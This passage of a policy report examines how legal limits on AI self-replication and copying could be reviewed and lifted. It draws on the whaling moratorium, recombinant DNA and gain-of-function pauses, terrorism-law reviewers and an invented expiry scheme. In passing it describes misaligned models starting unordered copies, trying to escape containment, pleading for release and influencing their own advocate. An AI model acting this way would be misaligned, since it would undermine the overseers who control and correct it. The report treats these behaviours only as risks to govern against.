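Since no single test is sufficient, several proposals leave the decision to expert agreement. The Statement on Superintelligence requires broad scientific consensus, and Finke notes that Scher and colleagues propose an established consensus that alignment methods work as the condition. The main advantage is flexibility, since a test written into law in 2027 could be useless by 2029, whereas experts can take account of discoveries the drafters did not foresee. A panel is also harder to game than a published test, because a company can train a model to pass the test but cannot be sure what will persuade sceptical researchers.

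The first disadvantage concerns the question put to the experts. Finke considers asking a council for the probability of a catastrophe over, say, 25 years, and ending the agreement once doing so would make little difference to that probability (the paper words the comparison the other way round, presumably by mistake). He expects governments to resist this because they may weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or be more or less cautious overall, and would feel that they had handed over a political decision. Governments could instead ask the council to judge solutions to a list of specific problems, somewhat like the prize problems in mathematics.

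There may also be no consensus among experts. Finke thinks a survey of American and Chinese experts today would yield many contradictory answers and no clear majority. He expects views to converge as the risks become more apparent, which seems optimistic, since models can spoil some of the evidence that would settle the matter. A strict definition of consensus also gives a small group a veto. If each of twenty experts independently had a 90% chance of being convinced, a requirement to convince at least eighteen would not be met about a third of the time, and a requirement to convince all twenty would not be met 88% of the time.

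The experts would not be independent either. Most of them would read the same system cards, which rely mainly on the developer's own tests. If those tests all miss the same problem, agreement among twenty experts is little better evidence than the opinion of one. Agreement among experts who had each run their own tests on the weights would be much stronger evidence, but the developer would have to give them access.

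Expert consensus alone is therefore a poor condition for lifting the limits, but it is a fairly good way to choose one. Experts who disagree about the chance of catastrophe might still agree that a particular model, under particular safeguards, starts copies nobody ordered less than once in a million actions, and agree on how to test this. Parliament could then decide whether that is rare enough, since researchers have no special authority to judge what risk is acceptable.

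## Moratoria that were meant to end with a scientific finding

Even if experts agree that a model is safe to copy, a limit on copying it ends only if the people who can lift it act on that finding. Governments and scientists have several times paused an activity to wait for research on its safety. Some of these pauses ended within a year or two. The best-known one that lasted longer is the ban on commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), a body of governments that regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, adopted the ban in 1982 and has never lifted it.

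### The whaling moratorium

Members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The clause, reproduced in California Coastal Commission (2010), committed the IWC to keep the ban under review using the best scientific advice and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess its effect on whale stocks and consider setting other limits. It passed by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, which met the three-quarters majority needed to change the Schedule, the IWC's binding rules. The clause required a review but had no sunset provision, so the limit would stay at zero unless three-quarters of those voting chose another number.

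Members had mixed reasons for the moratorium from the start. The IWC's *The 'moratorium'* recounts that they could not agree on catch limits because the data were too uncertain for the method they were using. They also disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable, and better science could address only the disagreement about data.

The IWC's Scientific Committee spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a new method for calculating safe catches for each stock. According to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, the procedure would ban catches from any population below 54% of its pre-hunting size and set quotas that let populations grow above 70%.

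The committee backed the procedure unanimously, but in 1993 the IWC declined to adopt it. The committee's chairman, the British scientist Philip Hammond, resigned and called the IWC's reasons political. He pointed out that adopting the procedure would not have committed anyone to ending the ban. A reader replied in The Independent's *Politics and science in the whaling debate* that Hammond could hardly expect a minority of whaling nations to dominate the IWC, and that nobody outside the committee had yet shown that its simulations were right.

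A year later the members accepted that the procedure completed the main scientific part of the work. However, the IWC's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) also barred anyone from using the procedure until the Schedule contained a complete supervision scheme, including inspectors and observers. The members wanted supervision because a safe quota does little good if a fleet can misreport its catch, and they had just learned that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales.

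Members then negotiated over the supervision scheme for twelve years. They disagreed about how many international observers to place on ships, how to track vessels, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who would pay. In 2004 the chairman, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a package in which the ban would lapse on a set day and whaling would take place only in national waters for an initial period of perhaps five years. Some governments objected to any link between finishing the scheme and lifting the ban. Japan's version failed in 2005, with 23 votes for and 29 against, and in 2006 the working group reported that the talks were at an impasse.

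The link gave opponents of whaling a reason never to finish the scheme. Each agreement on observers or DNA removed an obstacle to whaling, so a government that wanted to keep the ban could keep objecting that the details were inadequate. Some of these objections were surely sincere, but it was hard to tell which.

### From how many whales to whether to hunt them

By the 1990s many opponents of whaling no longer claimed that whale numbers were decisive. Animal People's *NGOs ask IWC to boost whale-watching, not whaling* (1995) quotes campaigners' statement that commercial whaling "cannot now be justified" even if shown to be sustainable. The US agency NOAA Fisheries still describes the moratorium as a temporary ban in *International Whaling Commission*. But according to the Dutch Treaty Database, the Dutch government objected in 2003 to the reservation that exempted Iceland from the ban when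 it rejoined the IWC, on the grounds that the ban was fundamental and longstanding. The Animal Welfare Institute's *2022* (2022) opposed even reopening talks on supervision.

In 2018 the members also changed the scientific standard. In the IWC's *Resolution 2018-5* (2018), known as the Florianópolis Declaration, they agreed that the IWC should ensure that whale populations recover to pre-industrial levels, and reaffirmed the ban in that context. Under the scientists' procedure, a stock at 80% of its original size could support some hunting, but under the declaration it still has to recover. Regular hunting also tends to keep a stock below its natural size, so if whaling is allowed only after full recovery, it would keep breaking that condition.

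Whaling states and their allies regard this as a breach of the 1946 treaty, whose stated purposes include the orderly development of the whaling industry. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018) records their arguments at that year's meeting. Norway called the IWC dysfunctional for ignoring this purpose. Iceland complained of "whale exceptionalism", meaning that its opponents refused to treat whales like other animals. Liberia objected to blind adherence to a measure that was supposed to be temporary.

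Their opponents answered that the members were entitled to decide this way. New Zealand's delegate said that the IWC had set catch limits, and the limits were zero. Costa Rica argued that many species had barely recovered, and the European Union pointed to unresolved discrepancies in counts of Antarctic minke whales, so the numbers were still partly in dispute. The British government's current objection is mainly moral. In Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*, a minister calls commercial whaling "unnecessarily cruel", an objection that does not depend on how many whales there are.

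The same members, advised by the same scientists, had little trouble agreeing on hunting by indigenous communities in Alaska, Greenland, Russia and the Caribbean. In 2018 they voted 58 to 7 to let the catch limits for these hunts renew automatically every six years, within safeguards, if the Scientific Committee advises that circumstances have not changed significantly. Most members already accepted the hunts, so they were willing to let a scientific finding decide whether the limits would be renewed.

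The moratorium on commercial whaling continues by default because changing the Schedule requires a three-quarters majority, and neither side had one in 2018. Japan's plan that year to reopen whaling of healthy stocks failed by 27 votes to 41, with 40% in favor. The Florianópolis Declaration, which supported the moratorium, passed by 40 to 27, or 60%, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 September 2018* (2018). If the members had written a sunset clause in 1982 that required a three-quarters majority to renew the ban, that level of support would have been too low to keep it.

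Whaling states could also escape the rule. Norway objected in 1982, so the ban has never bound it. Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the treaty, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) complained that the IWC had never properly considered changing the ban despite its legal duty to do so by 1990. From July 2019 Japan hunted commercially in its own waters, with limits that it said it would calculate by the IWC's method. A country outside the IWC was therefore using the scientists' procedure, without the international supervision that members had spent twelve years discussing. It is unclear whether this is worse for whales, since Japan also stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

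The latest attempt to reopen the question failed in October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed a discussion of the sustainable use of whales, which opened a path back to commercial whaling, but the proposal was no longer under consideration by the last day of the meeting (Alberts, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026). It was the country's third such attempt since 2022 (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Petition calls on Antigua and Barbuda to support a ban on commercial whaling*, 2026), and none has reached a successful vote. Iceland, one of the whaling countries, may stop for its own reasons, as its government plans to introduce a bill next spring that could permanently end whaling in its waters (Rhein-Zeitung, *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*).

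### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. The usual host, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut, and some researchers feared that an altered strain might escape carrying a toxin gene or a gene from a cancer-causing virus. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider writing guidelines.

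About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They still did not know how dangerous the experiments were, but they agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk, with sealed laboratories for the riskier experiments and the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside. They kept a few experiments off limits. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them in stages from the late 1970s, as the feared harms failed to appear.

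The pause on most experiments ended about seven months after the letter, when the researchers themselves judged that its condition had been met. They relied mainly on containment, because the evaluation of the hazards had hardly begun. They could do this only because Berg's group had allowed either containment or evaluation to end the pause. If the group had required proof that the molecules were harmless, the pause could have lasted for years.

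Critics objected that scientists had judged a limit on their own work, and that the organisers had kept wider questions, such as biological weapons and the alteration of human genes, off the agenda. Some of those questions came up again outside the conference. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk experiments planned at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a board of local residents, who spent months learning the science before reaching a decision. Early in 1977 the council allowed the work with some extra safeguards.

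### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The most controversial kind makes a virus deadlier or more contagious. In January 2012, after two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work. They ended it a year later.

The American government imposed a pause of its own in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu in federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals through the air, and asked scientists with existing grants to pause such work voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government adopted a policy on this research. It affected about twenty projects, and the NIH exempted roughly half of them before the pause ended.

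A federal biosecurity board advised on the policy, drawing on a long study of risks and benefits and a separate paper on ethics. In 2016 the board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. On 19 December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services published a framework for reviewing that share, and the NIH lifted the pause, a little over three years after it began.

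Officials decided that their own condition for ending the pause had been met. That condition required a policy, not a finding that the experiments were safe. This made it possible to end the pause, but how well it ended depended on the framework. Critics later complained that the department's reviewers met in private and saw very few projects.

On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, one day before a stricter oversight policy, written in 2024, was due to take effect. The suspension was to last at least until officials had replaced that policy, which he gave them 120 days to do. In July the NIH asked researchers on dozens of projects to stop some or all of their work. The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a replacement, but the suspension continued because it has no expiry date and can last for as long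 as officials take to write the new policy.

This is nearly the same approach as the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill, which would end once a new department had its staff and rules. The approach worked in 2014, though slowly. In 2025 it failed to produce rules on time, and scientists had no obvious way to make officials hurry.

### Why the endings differed

| Case | Who could keep the limit in place | Successor rules | Part played by the restricted group | Dispute over values | Result |
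|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling, 1982 | Just over a quarter of the governments voting | Catch procedure accepted in 1994, supervision never agreed | Whaling states voted, but were a minority | Strong from the start | In force after 40 years |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Researchers, voluntarily | Outlined at Asilomar, issued by the NIH in 1976 | Imposed the pause and wrote the first rules | Mostly kept off the agenda | Most work allowed after about seven months |
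| Gain of function, 2014 | White House and health officials | Written during the pause, published the day it ended | Gave evidence and advice | Some | Ended after three years |
| Gain of function, 2025 | White House | Existing policy set aside before a new one was ready | No formal part | Some, sharpened by the quarrel over the origin of COVID-19 | Outlasted the deadline for its successor |

None of these limits began with finished replacement rules. In the two that ended, people who wanted the work to resume either wrote the new rules or could advise the officials who did, and nobody needed committed opponents to agree. Whaling states had seats and votes, unlike most restricted groups, but the three-quarters rule meant they could use their votes mainly to block new restrictions, such as the South Atlantic whale sanctuary, which failed again in 2026.

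The whaling case also suggests that a partly finished set of successor rules can be worse than it looks. The catch procedure was ready, and anyone could have used it to predict how many whales a fleet might take. But the unfinished supervision scheme mattered more, because governments could disagree about it without admitting that they opposed all whaling.

These comparisons cannot show which feature caused which ending. Four yes-or-no features make sixteen possible combinations, and four cases cover at most four of them. Whaling also differs from the other cases in almost every way, since it involves a treaty, an industry and animals that many people love. Famous pauses, like famous sunset clauses, tend to be the ones people fought over.

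Scientific agreement does not by itself end a moratorium, since the IWC's scientists agreed unanimously and the ban continued. A moratorium can also end without scientific certainty, as it did when the biologists at Asilomar resumed work.

A fifth case helps to separate the effect of values from that of the other differences between the cases. In 1988 the American government stopped funding research that transplanted tissue from aborted foetuses into patients, and asked a panel of experts whether to allow it. Like the gain-of-function pauses, this was a national funding pause with an expert panel. A large majority of the panel said that the research was acceptable with safeguards, but the administration, which opposed abortion, extended the ban indefinitely in 1989. The ban ended only after an election brought in President Clinton, who lifted it two days after taking office in January 1993.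 Although this is only one more case, it makes it less likely that whaling is unusual merely because it involves a treaty.

### What this implies for a copying limit

A cap on human-ordered copies would probably end somewhat like the recombinant DNA pause. The companies would have most of the expertise and want to resume, and they could propose precautions that regulators would find hard to improve on. Regulators should worry that the companies would be judging their own safety, especially with billions of dollars in sales at stake, which the researchers at Asilomar did not have.

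A ban on self-replication has more in common with the whaling moratorium. If testers reported that a model starts copies nobody ordered less than once in a million actions, legislators who dislike the idea of AIs reproducing at all could accept the finding and still ask who will inspect the copies, how often, and at whose expense. These would be reasonable questions, but settling them could take twelve years. The Statement on Superintelligence already calls explicitly for public buy-in as well as scientific consensus.

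The comparison with the whaling ban is weaker in one respect. Many people want to keep that ban for the sake of the whales. Concern for AIs could lead people to want a replication ban to end, if they think AIs have an interest in reproducing, or to want it to stay, if they fear the mass production of suffering minds. It is hard to guess which group would be larger.

Legislators could reduce the risk of an endless dispute over supervision by writing the inspection rules into the same law as the ban. In 1994 every government could see that agreeing on observers would help to reopen whaling. If a legislature set the rules at the start, it would choose them before anyone knew which model would benefit, and opponents could not later block them one at a time. Opponents could still delay the technical updates needed as models changed, but the old rules would apply in the meantime.

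Legislators could also copy Berg's alternative condition and allow self-replication where an operator can contain it, even before anyone has verified the model's alignment. For example, a law could let a hospital's model start extra instances only on the hospital's own machines, up to a number that a human sets in advance. This permission would be narrower than general release, much as the weakened bacteria allowed only some experiments. AI is harder to contain, though, because a capable misaligned model, unlike a weakened bacterium, might try to escape.

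## Review bodies and the right to ask for an end

A review body has the job of judging whether a measure is still needed. Its influence depends heavily on what the law requires others to do with its findings. The whaling scientists, for example, finished their work, but nobody had to act on it.

### What a review body needs

Suppose a country bans AI self-replication and appoints a reviewer to report on the ban every year. Developers have the test results, and inspectors know how many unauthorised copies they have found. The reviewer needs the power to demand documents, or she will learn only what they choose to tell her. She also needs to be independent of those who enforce the ban. If the head of the inspectorate wrote the review, he would be judging whether his own staff should keep their jobs.

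A reviewer's answer will depend on how her question is worded. If she must report on how well the ban works, she will probably suggest ways to improve it. She can recommend ending the ban if she must say whether the country still needs it and whether a milder rule would do. She also needs a deadline before the renewal vote, so that her report can inform it.

A minister could ignore a reviewer's report for years if the law attached no consequence to it. The law can require him to explain himself within, say, 60 days. It can also end the ban by default for a model the reviewer has cleared unless parliament votes to keep it, so that the minister can't preserve the ban by ignoring the report.

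### Reviewers who can only advise

Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is one person, usually a senior lawyer, with a high security clearance. The role grew out of annual reports on the temporary anti-terrorism Acts. According to a history on the reviewer's website, the reviewer was to see all relevant papers, including ministers' correspondence. The government wanted someone whose reputation would lend authority to the conclusions, since some of the evidence would stay secret.

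The annual review was only a convention until the Terrorism Act 2000 required ministers to report to Parliament every year, according to the University of Birmingham's *The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* (2018). A section of a 2006 Act then required the Home Secretary to appoint a reviewer and lay the reports before Parliament. Counsel's *To review or monitor terror laws* notes that the section gives the reviewer no powers, staff or premises.

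Anderson (2015), in *The Independent Review of UK Terrorism Law*, argues that the independent reviewer, a post he held from 2011 to 2017, has influence because the reviewer is independent, has access to secrets and publishes promptly. Ministers value the reviewer's approval because the reviewer understands both the threat and the measures against it, and for the same reason criticism can be devastating. A favourable report can therefore help a power survive, a possibility Anderson seems to allude to in the subtitle of an earlier paper, "Searchlight or veil?"

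Criticism from a reviewer hasn't always been enough to end a power. Lord Carlile, the reviewer from 2001 to 2011, complained repeatedly that police overused the power to stop and search people without suspicion. The government replaced that power only after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it.

Ministers also have no deadline for responding. On 16 December 2025 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told MPs in *Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation Report 2024* (2025) that she would respond "in due course" to a report on laws against spying and foreign interference. The Home Office's *Government response to the report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats* (2025) is dated the same month, so the lack of a deadline did no harm in that case.

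Australia gave its equivalent, the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM), its own statute in 2010. The Monitor can summon witnesses and demand documents, and it also addresses a better question. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Reports of the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM)*, the Monitor considers whether the laws remain necessary and proportionate to the threat, and whether they protect individual rights.

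The Monitor's recommendations have had mixed results. In 2012 the first Monitor, Bret Walker, recommended repealing control orders and the intelligence service's power to detain people for questioning. The government kept both. Walker complained in his last report that he had seen no response to his recommendations. In 2014 the government introduced a bill to abolish his office, but later dropped it. Parliament repealed the detention power in 2020, after another Monitor had also recommended doing so. More recently, the Monitor's office announced that the government had accepted a recommendation to repeal an offence that applied to journalists who receive certain sensitive information.

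The department says that when the government hasn't replied to a report, either the report needed no reply, the government has considered its recommendations, or later laws have overtaken them. A government that dislikes a finding can therefore leave it unanswered until a new law makes it out of date, which would happen quickly in AI.

Reviewers also recommend new powers. INSLM's *Call for stronger laws on transnational repression* describes 20 recommendations on espionage and related offences, some of which would strengthen the law against foreign governments that intimidate people in Australia. Lord Lloyd's inquiry in Britain likewise recommended permanent anti-terrorism laws. Both may have been right, but these cases show that review does not always reduce a government's powers.

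### A reviewer with a default behind it

In Texas, the legislature sets a date on which a state agency will close unless legislators pass a bill to continue it, typically for 12 years. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), the commission's reviewers first ask whether the state still needs the agency. They must also ask how it could be less burdensome and still protect the public. For bodies that license occupations, they ask whether the rules are the least restrictive that would work and whether private certification could replace them. A reviewer of a copying limit could ask nearly the same questions, and could ask whether containment would protect people as well as a ban.

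A review begins with the agency's own account of its work. The commission's staff then investigate and publish recommendations, the commission holds a public hearing and votes, and the legislature decides. Anyone can comment confidentially before the staff publish their report. A similar channel for AI would let a developer's employees describe problems the company left out of its account.

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports that, in 603 reviews since 1977, Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes (7%) outright and abolished another 54 (9%) while moving or merging their work. The remaining 84% or so survived, many with changes. The legislature has enacted 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001, a high rate for an advisory body.

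This is partly because ten of the commission's twelve members are legislators, so some of the people who write the recommendations also vote on them. The commission is independent of the agencies it reviews but not of politics. Walker was more distant from politicians and had less effect on them.

Abolition by default has some force even in Texas's quietest years. The Sunset Advisory Commission reviewed only 12 bodies in 2024–25, and just three of them were subject to abolition. The legislature ended one of the three, the Lottery Commission, by not passing a bill to continue it. A separate bill moved the lottery to the state's licensing department, so Texans can still buy tickets. The 7% figure may similarly overstate how much government disappeared, since the Sunset Commission compiles its own totals and uses them to argue for its value.

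Texas's procedure would be slow for AI. The current cycle began in September 2025, and the legislature will vote between January and June 2027. If task horizons double every four months, they will double about five times between the agency's self-assessment and the final vote. The commission also refuses to hear individual appeals, so a company with one safe model would need to appeal elsewhere.

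### Canada's compulsory inquiry

Canada's Emergencies Act requires an inquiry after every emergency. The inquiry must report to Parliament within 360 days of the emergency's end. It is the only one of these reviews with a firm statutory deadline for reporting on a single event.

The government used the Act for the first time on 14 February 2022, when protesters in trucks were blocking central Ottawa and several border crossings. It banned some assemblies and told banks to freeze certain accounts. It revoked the emergency nine days later. Paul Rouleau, the judge the government chose to lead the inquiry, reported on 17 February 2023, one day before the deadline. He found that the government had met the Act's high threshold, though he said he had not reached this conclusion easily. He saw cabinet documents, but the government withheld the legal advice behind its decision.

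The courts have since disagreed with him. The Federal Court ruled in January 2024 that the use of the Act was unreasonable. The Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026), a summary of its judgment of 16 January 2026, reports that the court agreed and also found that the government had exceeded its legal authority and infringed the rights to free expression and to protection from unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) shows that it agreed on 22 October to hear the government's appeal, so the matter is still open.

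Rouleau and the judges considered largely the same events but reached different conclusions. They even shared some evidence. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (2024) reports that the Federal Court judge let the association file material from the inquiry, including evidence about the advice that the country's top civil servant gave the prime minister. The different outcomes are a reason not to rest a decision to lift limits on one respected person's judgement.

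The courts could check the government because Canada's Emergencies Act defines an emergency narrowly. CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026) gives the definition as an urgent and critical situation "of a temporary nature" that no other Canadian law can effectively deal with. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* notes that police had cleared other protests with their ordinary powers. Judges could review a limit on AI copying in a similar way if its condition were equally exact. But if that condition required the danger to be temporary, it might cover a sudden outbreak of AI copies and exclude the lasting danger from unaligned models.

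This review did not shorten the emergency, which had ended before the review began, but it could still make the next government more careful. For a copying limit that lasts for years, an inquiry that starts only after the limit ends would come far too late.

| Body | Main question | Access to evidence | What follows a finding | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK reviewer | How have these laws worked? | Secret papers, by clearance and custom | Minister lays the report before Parliament | Some influence, but stop-and-search changed only after a court ruling |
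| Australian Monitor | Are these laws still necessary and proportionate? | Can demand documents | Recommendations, with no deadline for a reply | Detention power repealed eight years after the first recommendation |
| Texas commission | Does the state still need this agency? | Agency's own report, staff research, public comments | Agency closes unless the legislature acts | 42 abolished and 54 merged or moved, in 603 reviews |
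| Canadian inquiry | Why did the government declare the emergency, and how did it use its powers? | Most papers, without the legal advice | Report to Parliament | Supported the government, and two courts then ruled against it |

### Why reviews disappoint

The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports parliaments abroad, published *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* by Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022). They argue that when emergency laws outlive their sunset clauses, the fault usually lies with the review before renewal. A committee of MPs, for example, spent 32 minutes considering a five-year renewal of an Act restricting terrorist suspects.

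Molloy and colleagues attribute some weak reviews of temporary powers to how the laws were drafted. Canada's 2001 anti-terrorism law let Parliament renew the powers by a resolution of both houses, without examining how they had been used. Legislators also work from poor information. Britain's equality regulator complained that the government's reports on its coronavirus powers gave minimal detail and left out their effect on human rights. The legal scholar Emily Berman, whom they cite, found that the US Congress had relied on incomplete and sometimes misleading information about counter-terrorism laws, partly because it had failed to ask for better.

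Molloy and colleagues see no ideal reviewer. An agency that carries out a law has the best data but a motive to present it favourably. Parliamentary committees can turn a review into a party quarrel. An independent expert avoids both problems but has no democratic mandate. They recommend that the law itself specify what the review covers, when it happens, who conducts it and what procedure follows. They offer as a model a Tasmanian climate law that requires reviewers to consider whether it is achieving its aims and whether it needs additional measures. This wording is specific, but in a law limiting AI replication it would direct the reviewer to look for restrictions to add but not for ones to remove.

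The political scientist John Finn thinks sunset clauses work if they produce information and deliberation, however many laws end. This seems partly right, since a careful review may show that a law should stay. But if reviews never change anything, it's hard to tell whether they involve real deliberation or are just a formality. A fairer measure would be how often a recommendation changes the law.

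The study relies on selected examples from terrorism and COVID-19 laws. It doesn't compare laws that had thorough reviews with similar laws that had poor ones, so its claim that better reviews make sunsets effective is plausible but untested.

### AI evaluators with no power to act

A limit on AI copying would need reviewers who understand AI, and governments have been setting up institutes to test AI systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the rules of 19 countries and the European Union, none of which hosts a developer of the most advanced models. Eleven of the twenty have an AI evaluation body, but only the EU's, the European AI Office, can act on what it finds. It supervises models already on the market and can fine their developers.

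UK AISI, whose replication tests are among the most useful evidence in this field, has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. If it found that a model was starting copies nobody had ordered, it could tell the company and the public but couldn't compel a change. Ministers also wouldn't have to lift limits on a model that it found to be safe.

Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluating AI. Ninety provide for self-assessment, thirty allow independent evaluation, and some do both. Only six are binding law, and two of those impose a duty on the model's developer, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Most of the documents that call for tests don't say what counts as passing. Only four provisions involve testing whether people can stop or override a system, three of them in the Australian state of New South Wales. The state's framework also covers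 limits on self-replication, but it binds only the state's own agencies.

The survey is a working paper, and its counts give a line of guidance the same weight as a clause in a statute. It also leaves out the United States and China, where a copying limit would matter most. Its main finding is still striking, because the institutes that know the most about the tests have the least authority over what happens next.

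An institute with the power to act would not necessarily be a good reviewer of a copying limit. If the European AI Office imposed such a limit and also judged whether to end it, it would be reviewing its own decision. The institute that runs the tests and the official who enforces the limit should work for different bodies.

### Developers, agencies and campaigners as judges

Everyone who knows enough to judge a copying limit seems to have a stake in it. Developers earn money from copies, so most would want a cap lifted. An established company might prefer to keep the cap if it already had permission for a million copies and its newer rivals didn't. Security agencies would take much of the blame for an escape, and they can hide weak reasoning behind classified evidence. They might also run their own copies under an exemption, in which case the limit would barely affect them.

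Campaign groups bear none of the commercial cost of the limits. A group founded to warn about runaway AI would lose donors and purpose if it said the danger had passed, and its staff probably joined because they already thought the danger was great. A group that campaigns for AI rights would lean toward ending the limits. These groups are useful critics because they have a motive to look for faults that developers miss, but a panel of them would reach predictable conclusions.

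A biased reviewer can still provide good evidence when its verdict goes against its bias. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being safe to copy, and its developer would call it safe 99% of the time if it were and 70% of the time if it weren't. If the developer calls it safe, the chance that it is safe rises only to 59%, but if the developer calls it unsafe, the chance falls to 3%. Suppose also that a security agency would call 95% of unsafe models unsafe, along with 60% of safe ones. Starting again from 50%, the agency's warning would lower the chance only to 39%, while its approval would raise it to 89%.

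A law could use this by letting interested parties testify but not vote, and by giving special weight to their concessions. If the developer and the agency independently concluded that the model was safe, the chance that it was safe would be 92%. But agencies often rely on developers' own tests, and the second opinion then adds much less.

### Who may ask for an end

If a reviewer reports every few years, a safe model may stay restricted for most of that time, so somebody should be able to ask sooner for the restriction to end. The restricted AIs can't, because the law treats them as property and so gives them no standing, which is the right to bring a matter before a court or official body. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

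Legislatures could change this. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a US appeals court dismissed a case brought in the name of whales and dolphins against the Navy's use of sonar. Congress had not given animals the right to sue under the relevant laws, but the court saw nothing in the Constitution to stop Congress from doing so.

Appointing an advocate would be a smaller step. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and two guardians speak for it, one nominated by the Crown and the other by the Māori tribes connected to the river. An advocate for AI systems could petition in her own name as a public official, which would avoid the question of whether an AI is a person. She would be most needed to challenge the ban on self-replication, because companies have little reason to fight it.

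It is less clear what she should argue. After a modest amount of training, Hao and Ho's models changed their view of being copied, so she couldn't simply report a client's wishes. She might conclude that a limit protects AIs from mass exploitation and argue for keeping it. Her appointment would also be political, since a minister who wanted the ban to last could choose someone who thought AIs had no interests.

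The most serious objection is that a misaligned AI would also plead for release, perhaps more eloquently than an aligned one. Suppose one model in ten is misaligned. If every model pleads, the chance that a pleading model is misaligned is still 10%. If all the misaligned models plead but only half of the aligned ones do, the chance rises to 18%. But a reviewer who treated pleas as suspicious for this reason would teach misaligned models to keep quiet. Reviewers should therefore not treat either a plea or silence as evidence of alignment.

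This argument counts against trusting an AI's plea, but much less against giving the AI an advocate. Defence lawyers speak for guilty clients as well as innocent ones, and courts can handle this because they judge the evidence. An AI might say that testers had mislabelled a log file, for instance, and anyone could check that without trusting the AI. The advocate should pass on checkable claims like this and leave out the AI's assurances about its own motives. She would also need protection from her client's influence, since a capable model that talked to her every day could shape her views. Britain's special advocates are a rough precedent. They represent people in secret hearings and generally can't take instructions from them after seeing the secret evidence.

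The advocate, not the AI, should hold the right to petition, because if every instance could petition, a model with a million copies could file a million petitions and bring the review body to a halt.

Developers would be better-funded petitioners, with test results, lawyers and a reason to act quickly. But each would petition about its own models and the restrictions that cost it money, so developers would often challenge the cap on human-ordered copies but rarely the ban on self-replication. Fixed deadlines like those in the AI Kill Switch Act would also exclude later evidence. A better rule would let a company petition again when it had new results, perhaps up to twice a year for each model.

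Automatic review doesn't depend on anyone asking for it, so it would cover models whose makers had gone bankrupt or saw no profit in self-replication. It would also use effort on models nobody wants to copy. If developers released 40 models a year and each took one team three months to examine, the country would need ten teams. Automatic reviews can also become routine, as Ireland's annual renewals did, so it helps if someone can demand a decision between scheduled reviews.

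Under Canada's Emergencies Act, twenty of the more than 300 members of the House of Commons, or ten senators, can force their chamber to debate and vote on a motion to revoke a declaration of emergency. They can't end the emergency themselves, and if the vote fails, it continues. If a limit on AI replication had the same rule, a small group of legislators could force a vote on it at any time, and a deadlock would leave the limit in place.

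## A complete expiry scheme for a copying limit

In this invented example, a country with a parliament of 100 members bans AI self-replication from 1 January 2028. The law combines an expiry date, a review body, a lifting condition and a snap-back, which automatically restores a lifted limit for a fixed time after a defined event.

| Term | In the example |
|---|---|
| Limit | An AI may start a copy of itself only if a human approves that copy |
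| Expiry | 1 January 2030, unless parliament renews the law for two more years |
| Review body | Nine experts, who report six months before each expiry date |
| Renewal | Needs 51 votes the first time, then 60, 70 and 80 |
| Lifting condition | Seven of the nine find that a model starts unapproved copies less than once in a million actions |
| Steps after such a finding | The model may have 10 self-started copies running at once, then 1,000 after 90 days, then any number after another 90 days if its operator registers each one |
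| Snap-back | If a self-started copy turns up on a machine whose owner did not agree to run it, that model needs human approval again for 60 days |

### Reviewers clear a model early

On 1 September 2028 seven reviewers clear a model that hospitals use. It is allowed ten self-started copies at first, 1,000 from 30 November, and any number from 28 February 2029. Every other model still needs approval. If the hospital model is safe, the law has worked as its drafters hoped, because the limit on that model ended ten months before the expiry date and no minister had to risk blame by ending it.

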